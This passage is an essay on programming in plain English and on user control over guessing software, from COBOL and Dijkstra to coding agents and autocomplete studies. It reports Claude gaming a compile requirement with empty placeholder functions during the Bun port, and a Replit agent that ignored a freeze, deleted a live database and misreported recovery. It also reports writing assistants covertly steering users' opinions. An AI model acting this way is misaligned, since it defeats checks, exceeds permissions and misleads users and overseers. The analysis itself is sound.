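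A manager might be able to read that line of COBOL, but a programmer who typed "work out the pay from the hours and the rate" would get an error. More recent English-like languages have the same limitation. Hackaday's *Programming in Plain English* (2020) describes one that accepts "erase the screen" and "blank out the screen" but not "blank the screen".

Jean Sammet, who had helped design COBOL, wanted to go further. In a 1966 talk, *The use of English as a programming language*, she made a "personal plea" for programming in English or whatever language the programmer normally spoke. In *English for the computer*, Frederick Thompson (1966) thought that few people would question the goal but that everyone in the field had "deep reservations" about its feasibility. His paper described the ideas behind an experimental system called DEACON.

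Others questioned the goal. In the title of a 1972 article, I. D. Hill asked whether it would really be nice to write programs in ordinary English.

### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known objection in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). He began with the common complaint that computers obeyed even obviously mistaken instructions. Unlike Teitelman, who wanted computers to guess what the programmer meant, Dijkstra wanted them to reject more mistakes. He considered high-level languages a significant improvement on machine code because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer.

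People who wanted to program in English assumed that if the machine did more of the work, the programmer would have less to do. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating also takes work, and changing how people and machines communicate can add work for both. Someone who programs in English doesn't have to learn a formal syntax, but does have to find out how the machine has interpreted each sentence.

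Formal notation reduces this work by restricting what people can write. If a programmer declares that one field holds a date and another holds a name, then tries to subtract the name from the date, many languages will reject the program before it runs. English grammar allows "Deduct the name from the date", even though the sentence makes no sense. Dijkstra thought that the "naturalness" of ordinary language came down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

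Dijkstra drew support from the history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that the symbols of Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz eventually let schoolchildren do what had once required genius. His account simplifies a large subject, and mathematicians still write much of their reasoning in ordinary sentences, but an equation such as x² + 10x = 39 is easier to work with than the same problem in words.

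Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in people's native languages would be as hard to build as to use. For decades he seemed right about building them, but language models now handle ordinary English well. His claim about using them is harder to dismiss, because even a machine that interpreted English perfectly could not find in the instructions a decision the writer had never made.

### "Remove duplicate customers and keep the latest order"

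Suppose a shop owner asks for a program to "remove duplicate customers and keep the latest order", and the records include these:

| Name | Phone | Order placed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Lee | 555 0142 | 3 March | Delivered |
| A. Lee | 555 0142 | 9 May | Cancelled |
| Ann Lee | missing | 1 June | Delivered |
| Raj Patel | missing | 2 June | Delivered |

The request sounds clear, but it leaves a lot to decide:

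- Do two records belong to the same customer if they share a phone number, a name or both? Families share phones, and two people may be called Ann Lee.
- Does a cancelled order count as the latest?
- Does "latest" refer to when the customer placed the order, paid for it or received it? What if two orders have the same date?
- Should the program delete the older orders, which the accountant may need, or attach them to the remaining customer record?
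- Should it also remove the older orders of customers who have no duplicate records?
- If the duplicates have different addresses, which one should it keep?
- Should it change the database or produce a cleaned-up copy?

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, a programmer could write:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ON (phone) *
FROM orders
ORDER BY phone, placed DESC;
```

This query groups the orders by phone number and keeps the newest in each group. As Dijkstra would have expected, the formal language required the programmer to choose a column that identifies duplicates and a column that determines which order is latest.

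It did not force the others. The query counts cancelled orders because the programmer didn't exclude them. It also treats all missing phone numbers as equal, so it groups Ann Lee's June order with Raj Patel's and keeps only Patel's. The shop would be left with one cancelled order and one order from Patel.

A formal program can therefore be written without anyone thinking about every case. Its advantage is that someone who knows the language can work out from the query what will happen to Raj Patel, which nobody could do from the original request. A language model can write this SQL for the shop owner, but an owner who can't read it won't get that benefit.

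### Instructions written for people

In *Natural language programming*, Miller (1981) studied what people leave out when they write procedures. At IBM, he asked 14 college students with no computing experience to imagine they were clerks and write instructions for a new colleague. The six tasks used three files of employee records. One task was to list everyone over 50 who earned more than eight dollars an hour.

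The 14 students together left out only one necessary step in each of the two easiest tasks, but 54 in the hardest, which involved all three files. When explaining how to calculate pay, some didn't mention multiplying the hours by the hourly wage.

The students never wrote what to do if a condition was false. Miller showed about two dozen other people an extract that told the clerk to see if a person was over 50 and then write down the name. He asked what they would do if the person was younger. Almost all replied that of course they would go on to the next person. Miller compared this with the instructions on a shampoo bottle to wet the hair, apply shampoo, rinse and repeat, which never end if taken literally, although people know when to stop.

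Readers also needed context from outside the step to understand 42% of the students' references to data, and for more than half of these, the previous line was not enough. Miller also noticed that people tend to state the main action first and add conditions later. In his example about packing Christmas decorations, the instruction to pack only unbroken ones comes last, so a computer that carried out each sentence as it arrived would already have packed the broken ones.

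Miller concluded that an unrestricted English interface would not be feasible for years, and doubted that one would let just anyone become a programmer. He thought the students might have left steps out of their instructions because they seemed obvious, or because they hadn't fully worked out the procedure. The difference matters more now than it did in 1981, because a language model can supply an obvious step such as "go on to the next person". But if a shop owner has never thought about cancelled orders, the model can only choose a rule or prompt the owner for one.

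Alan Biermann, Bruce Ballard and Anne Sigmon tested a working system called NLC with students in the early 1980s. Users typed English commands and watched them take effect on a table of sample data, so they could often spot a misreading immediately and rephrase the command. They could also save a series of commands and reuse it as a program. Seeing the results would help the shop owner only if the sample included the awkward cases, such as someone without a phone number, like Raj Patel.

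### Vibe coding

In January 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that English was the hottest new programming language. Two years later he coined the term "vibe coding", which *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes as telling an AI system in ordinary language what the program should do and accepting the code with little or no review. Agents such as Claude Code can now plan a change, write it, run tests and fix what fails, often without help.

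Unlike a COBOL programmer, a vibe coder doesn't have to find the exact wording the system accepts. But English hasn't become a programming language in the way COBOL is, because the agent writes code in a formal language such as Python, the computer runs that code, and the next change starts from it. If a shop owner kept only the English request and had an agent write the program again next year, the new version might treat cancelled orders differently.

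Programmers can safely ignore the machine code that a compiler produces from COBOL, because the rules of COBOL determine what that code must do. No such rules determine what a coding agent's Python must do when the request is written in English.

The first request is also rarely complete. *SWE-Together* (2026) evaluates coding agents over whole sessions, using a simulated user based on the requests in a real session. It counts how often the simulated user corrects the agent, because two agents may produce similar code with very different amounts of help. The user's instructions in such a session include all the corrections. Some corrections address misunderstandings, but others may add requirements the user recognised only after seeing the result, as Sheil had observed of clients who commission software.

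### How an agent knew what Bun should do

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs and does many related jobs for developers. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in the programming language Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused many crashes and leaks in Bun. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used coding agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May.

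Sumner's account isn't independent, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, he works for the company, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5. But one of his claims, that Anthropic was already using the Rust version in Claude Code, has some outside support. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release.

Sumner did much more than type "rewrite Bun in Rust". He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Claude also wrote a document on how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. While one wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw only the changes, not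 the writer's reasoning.

His English instructions still went wrong. When he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Empty functions compile, so this did what he had asked, but it wasn't what he wanted. He added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

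The agents also had much more than English instructions to work from. The Zig code specified what almost every part of Bun did. Bun's tests, about 60,000 on Linux with over a million individual checks, were in TypeScript, so they could run on the new version without translation. At one stage the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on every platform, with none deleted or skipped.

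Sumner used English mainly to explain how to do the work, while the existing code and tests determined what the finished program should do. If he had given the agents only a description of Bun's features, they would have had to decide many details that the Zig code had already settled.

Even this specification had gaps. Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the translation, all of which his team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a check also added a file to a list. Zig ran the check in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of release versions, so those versions never added the file. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had used at least 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the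 new limit. The tests had not caught either error.

The old code was also an imperfect guide to what Sumner wanted, because it contained the memory errors he was trying to remove. His agents copied at least one error from the old Zig code, an attempt to use a position just past the end of a list. *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026), a study of agents that write blockchain programs, points out that matching an existing program shows that an agent has followed the author's intent only where the program does what its author wanted.

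The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand, and says his team would never have attempted it. The port is impressive evidence that agents can translate one formal language into another under close supervision. But it is much weaker evidence about programming from an English description alone, because few new projects begin with a working version and a million checks.

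### Turning a request into tests

Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, wants language models to help write the missing checks as well as the code. He calls this intent formalisation. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or to remove every number that repeats (1, 3, 4). A typical model will write code for the first interpretation without mentioning the second.

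The simplest check is a test, which gives the correct output for one input. Other checks state a rule that every output must satisfy, and a full specification can be precise enough for another program to prove that the code meets it. Lahiri expects people to choose how much checking they need.

He and his colleagues built a system called TiCoder that asks users about tests. A language model writes several possible programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, using this score:

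score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

Suppose five of ten programs for the shop keep Ann Lee's cancelled order and five ignore it. A test of this case scores 5 ÷ 5 = 1, and TiCoder can discard half the programs whichever answer the owner gives. A test that nine programs pass and one fails scores only 1/9, because the likely answer would eliminate just one program. TiCoder also saves the approved tests, so anyone who changes the program later can run them again. The method resembles that of Mayer and colleagues, who used questions to choose between programs inferred from examples.

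Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 people, nine from universities and six from industry (*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, 2024). For each of three tasks, participants had to pick the correct program from a list of suggestions or say that none was correct.

| Help given | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| None | 40% |
| Approve or reject two tests | 84% |
| Type the correct output for two tests | 64% |

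Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort when they used the tests. But the researchers chose the tasks and tests so that each test eliminated one or two of the five suggestions, and tests may be less useful in practice.

Participants who had to supply outputs made mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to type the answer themselves entered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. Accepting a wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

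TiCoder also asks only about cases where its programs disagree. If all ten treated missing phone numbers as equal, it would not ask about Raj Patel.

### Specifications can be wrong too

A rule can cover many more cases than a test. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models translate descriptions of functions into rules about their outputs. At best, GPT-4 wrote a correct rule for 96% of a set of Python problems, and its correct rules caught up to 81% of faulty programs on average. The models' rules also caught 64 errors in a collection of real errors from Java projects, or about one in eight according to Lahiri.

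A correct rule may still be too weak. For the second meaning of "remove duplicates", GPT-4 wrote that every number in the result must appear exactly once in the original list. An empty result satisfies this rule because it contains no numbers to check. Lahiri's version adds that the result must include every number that appears only once in the original list. People miss such gaps too, and Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had rated as "strong" even though it had the same fault.

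Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested whether agents could write complete specifications for 581 problems from programming contests. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8%, and the other leading models on 51.1% to 57.8%. The paper illustrates the kinds of mistake with a simpler problem, finding the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A faulty specification might accept any place where the number occurs, so proving that a program met it would not show that the program finds the first one.

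Agents often failed to specify problems they could write correct code for. When the researchers had a language model judge the specifications instead of running them against test cases, it missed 26% of the failures. Newer models will probably do better, but contest problems are easier in one important way, because their writers have already stated every condition and the shop owner hasn't.

Complete specifications have worked for network software, where detailed English standards already exist. A system called 3DGen helped turn such standards into formal descriptions of 20 network formats, which other tools used to generate programs that read those formats. Two programmers may interpret an English standard differently, as the Internet's designers found, but tools that follow the same formal description should accept the same messages.

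### English above, formal text below

If English replaced formal languages, programmers would read code as rarely as they now read machine code. For small jobs this has largely happened. Someone can ask an agent to rename 200 holiday photos by date, then look through the folder without ever opening the program. This works because the user can see all the results. A shop's customer database is too large to check this way, and the program may run for years on records that don't exist yet. Better models will make more sensible choices about matters such as cancelled orders, but the owner will still need a way to find out what those choices were.

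The opposite view is that people will always need formal languages, because something has to specify exactly what the computer does. The Bun port supports this view, since the agents relied heavily on Zig, Rust and the tests. But Dijkstra assumed that the person giving the instructions had to either write formal text or do without it, whereas Sumner got about a million lines of it while giving most of his instructions in English.

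For software that other people depend on, the evidence best supports having people state what they want in ordinary language while agents produce code and tests that computers can check. *Agents as Software* (2026) argues for extending this to the agents themselves, with developers writing specifications for agents and using programs to examine their prompts, plans and tools before deploying the agents.

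It is hard to check that the formal text matches the request, because the person who knows what they meant often can't read it. TiCoder's approach is promising because the user judges an example instead of the code. So far it has worked on short, self-contained functions. Lahiri acknowledges that real software is harder to specify, partly because most of the work is changing existing programs.

An agent could show the shop's owner two cases, Ann Lee's cancelled order and Raj Patel's missing phone number, and ask what should happen in each. It could then save the answers as tests. The owner would not have to read any SQL, and a later agent could not change how the program treats those two customers without failing a test.

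## User control when the computer guesses

The shop's owner keeps control of the decision when the agent shows them Ann Lee's cancelled order and asks what to do with it, but loses control when the agent quietly picks a rule, even a sensible one. Interface designers were already arguing about this in the 1990s, when software could guess far less.

### Sliders or agents

At two conferences in early 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate software themselves or hand tasks over to it. A magazine printed excerpts later that year as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

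Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect within about a tenth of a second, and can reverse each step. His FilmFinder displayed about 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity, and showed titles once fewer than 25 films remained. Users narrowed the selection themselves, for example by dragging a slider to remove long films, so the program never had to guess their taste.

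Shneiderman also showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases had clearly taken longer. Some lines of dots that looked like a bug turned out to be people from one county, brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for that pattern.

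Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, used "software agent" to mean a program that learns a person's habits, takes the initiative and keeps running while the person does something else. In Kasbah, a marketplace her group had built, someone could tell an agent to sell a CD for $12, go as low as $9, and hold out until the end of two months. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. She thought people would need this kind of help because the web was too large and disorderly to lay out on a screen, and most of its new users had little training. She said she would want somebody else to repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it herself.

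Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, because no agent can predict every film a person might want. She imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted promising areas of the display. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He said software could adapt out of sight, just as a car engine can adjust to the temperature as long as pressing the pedal always makes the car go. Both thought users must be able to understand and control an agent.

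Shneiderman and Maes still differed over responsibility. Shneiderman feared that talk of intelligent agents would encourage people to blame the computer for failures that were the fault of programmers or operators. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but did not see why agents differed from other software in this respect.

Agreement was also easier because Maes had deliberately chosen tasks where mistakes would do little harm. If an agent recommended the wrong web page, it was "not a big deal". She expected it to be very hard to build agents that were always right. The debate is therefore of little help in judging an agent with access to something valuable.

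Shneiderman considered natural-language interfaces a commercial failure and expected speech to remain useful only in niches. Those judgments have dated badly, but his case for predictability doesn't depend on them. Better language understanding may even have strengthened that case, since people now delegate much more to computers.

### Predicting, seeing and undoing

During one of the debates, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all of them were unusable. The camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. The colleague didn't know this and pointed the camera at the stage in general, so it focused on a poster behind the speakers.

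A sentence of instruction would have saved the photographs, because the camera followed a fixed rule. Such an instruction is harder to write for a language model, because its interpretation of a request can depend on anything earlier in the conversation. Users who can't predict a system may also lose the benefit of its good guesses. Shneiderman pointed to cockpits and nuclear reactor control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped.

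An unpredictable guess does less harm if people can see and reverse it. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson recalls a Saturday evening in an Apple building when the energy management system turned off the lights on a father and his six-year-old daughter because nobody was expected to be there at that hour. The girl immediately asked who had done it. That mistake was obvious, but nothing alerts the user when an agent files an important email in the wrong folder.

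Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who studied how people use technology, listed what people would need before they felt comfortable with agents. In Norman's *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1994, reprinted 1997), he asked for four things:

- People can find out what an agent has done for them.
- Private matters stay private.
- The agent takes no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission.
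- People can trace the sequence of actions and undo any they object to.

Norman admitted that designers did not yet know how to provide all this. He expected people to want to know about every action at first and then to find full reports annoying, so he thought they should be able to reduce the detail. They would still want the details available, just as many people look over their bank statements although they seldom find an error.

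Interlisp's DWIM nearly met the first and last of these conditions, but in the "delete *$" story it acted without permission. Google's Verbatim setting lets people turn off the guessing altogether, if they know the setting exists. Microsoft's Office Assistant mostly offered help, and it annoyed people even though it did nothing they needed to undo. Norman's conditions are therefore necessary for comfort but probably not sufficient.

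The ability to undo actions is the hardest condition to meet when an agent works outside a single program. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but no one can undo an email once a customer has read it.

### Making the agent look clever

The musician and computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to agents even if they worked as intended. In his essay *Agents of Alienation*, he argued that people adjust themselves to make an agent seem intelligent, and specifically that "you make yourself dumb."

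He described this as a gradual process. A person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart, and starts to see it as somewhat like a person. Then they start to see themselves as somewhat like the program, and limit what they do to the categories it can represent. An agent makes this worse because it keeps a model of its user, and Lanier expected that model to be a cartoon. An agent might infer from someone's interest in Balinese ritual that they like travel, and offer them a travel game show. If people then choose from what the agent offers, their choices seem to confirm the cartoon.

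Lanier's example was Apple's Newton, a handheld computer. He saw its owners contorting themselves to take simple notes and favouring tasks that fitted its database, such as "Call Mom!" Siri's users later made a similar adjustment, dropping words from their questions until one worked. But they did this knowingly and still used fuller sentences on other occasions, so the effect was milder than Lanier feared.

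Maes accepted part of this criticism. She said that someone who never repairs a car won't learn about cars, but can learn about something else as long as a mechanic is available. This answers the objection that people lose skills, but not Lanier's concern that they might lose sight of what they wanted.

Lanier and Maes were closer on the practical remedy than either suggested. Lanier said he would be satisfied if people could see and edit the agent's profile of them, although he thought the program would then no longer be an agent. One of Maes's design principles, which Shneiderman quoted with approval, was to make the user model available to the user.

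### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

Lanier offered observations but no measurements. Researchers have since tested a narrower version of his claim by measuring whether a program that suggests endings for people's sentences changes what they think.

In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences in reply to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that used GPT-3 to suggest continuations whenever they paused, and they could accept the suggestions one word at a time with the tab key. The researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions so that its suggestions favored social media for one group and opposed it for the other.

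Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Compared with people who wrote unaided, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Some of this result probably came from people accepting text to finish sooner, since those who took less than 160 seconds were affected most. But there was still a clear difference among people who spent four to six minutes, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any words from the assistant.

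Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Few people noticed the slant. Only 30% disagreed that the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable when it contradicted their own view, and 10% did when it agreed with them.

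The experiment covered only one topic. The survey came in the same session, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The researchers also made their assistant much more one-sided than a company normally would, so the result shows what such a tool can do, which may differ from what the tools in ordinary email programs do.

A later study, *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), suggests how it happens. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with a similar assistant, and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. They found that people often stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. One said they would never have thought of "misinformation" or "hate speech" unprompted. Another read each suggestion in full at first, but after about four sentences was pressing tab without reading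 to the end. The assistant also influenced people who disagreed with it, because they wrote rebuttals on subjects it had raised.

The participants nevertheless felt in control. One denied being influenced, reasoning that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". They could reject any suggestion but not choose which ones appeared. About 31% of the text came from the assistant, yet people finished only about 7.5% sooner, because reading suggestions took up much of the time they might have saved.

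Mor Naaman of Cornell University worked on both studies. He and his colleagues extended the work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, with more than 2,500 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026), people who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying that his team warned people about the bias before and after the task, and "nothing helped".

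Warnings do seem to work in other settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The disclosure also made the chatbot seem more manipulative and less warm. An accepted writing suggestion may be harder to discount than a chatbot's argument because it becomes part of the writer's own sentence. But the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure that this explains the different results.

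Disclosing an assistant's values may also make people warier in general without helping them pick out the slanted suggestions. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who were given an overview of an assistant's values relied on its suggestions less, even though most of the suggestions were neutral with respect to those values.

An assistant can steer people without having a political opinion. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 Indians and Americans wrote about their own cultures. Inline suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western styles, and saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians. This is fairly close to Lanier's prediction, since people described their own lives in the terms that the software made easy.

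These findings complicate intent inference because designers often treat an accepted suggestion as evidence that the program guessed correctly, much as search companies treat clicks. A writer who had never thought about hate speech had no intention on the subject for the program to guess. If a company trains a model on accepted suggestions, the model may get better at producing things people will agree to rather than at recognising what they mean, and the figures would not show the difference. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

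### How developers draw the line

OpenAI and Anthropic publish principles for how their models should interpret requests. In what it calls a constitution, released in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" probably wants a few to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the one a programmer asked about, it should mention the second bug but need not fix it.

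OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should consider the intention and context behind an instruction as well as its wording, and ask when a request is too unclear. In one of its examples of what can go wrong, a user asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and loses all the files on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI aim for much the same behaviour but organise the problem differently. Anthropic distinguishes what a person wants right now from the purpose behind it and from standards they would not think to mention, such as keeping a program in the language they wrote it in. OpenAI puts more weight on whose instructions take priority, with its own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's, and then on reading each instruction in its spirit. Both approaches require the model to use judgment, and neither company gives users a procedure for predicting how it will read a particular sentence.

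Software developers have reason to want less of this judgment. In its April 2025 guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned them that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred what people wanted more freely. Prompts that had worked before might therefore need rewriting, but a single clear sentence would usually correct unwanted behaviour. Anthropic gave similar advice about its Claude 4 models that year. Developers who had liked earlier models doing more than they were asked might now have to request the extra work, for instance by asking for a dashboard with as many useful features as possible instead of just a dashboard.

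A model that follows instructions literally suits a developer who has tested a prompt and wants it to behave the same way for every customer. It also suits a programmer who asks for one change and doesn't want others. It is worse for people who don't know what to specify, such as a beginner who doesn't think to mention visas when asking for travel advice.

Even a literal model has to interpret English, so it doesn't give users the guarantee that a formal language does. The literal reading also isn't always the safe one, as Sumner found when Claude filled Bun with empty functions.

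### The Replit database

A misreading matters more when the model can act on it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting publicly about his progress. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

The public record doesn't support the explanation that the agent misunderstood its user. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, and no plausible reading of that instruction allows it to delete the database. The agent later wrote that it had ignored the freeze and had "panicked". These statements are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin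 that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

The damage was possible because the agent could run destructive commands on the live database and the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

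These measures would have helped whether the agent had misread an instruction, ignored one or made some other error, because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it. They also satisfy Norman's demand for permission in a way that a better-worded prompt can't. In Horvitz's terms, they let the agent act on uncertain guesses in a practice copy but keep the threshold for touching the live data high.

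### Checking with the user first

Seth Herd, a researcher who writes about the alignment of advanced AI, has proposed making "do what I mean and check" the central goal of such systems. The system would try to follow instructions as the person giving them intended. Before doing anything important, it would describe its interpretation and the results it predicts, then wait for approval. Herd sees this as easier than giving a machine a complete and correct set of human values, because people could correct its mistakes along the way.

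The main difficulty is that checking a plan protects people only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one, and an advanced system would be most useful for plans they could not have made themselves. Asking about every step would be exhausting, so the system would have to guess which steps the person cares about enough to be asked. It would also write the description that the person approves. Most people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment thought one-sided suggestions were balanced, so a person's approval of a plan may partly reflect how the system described it.
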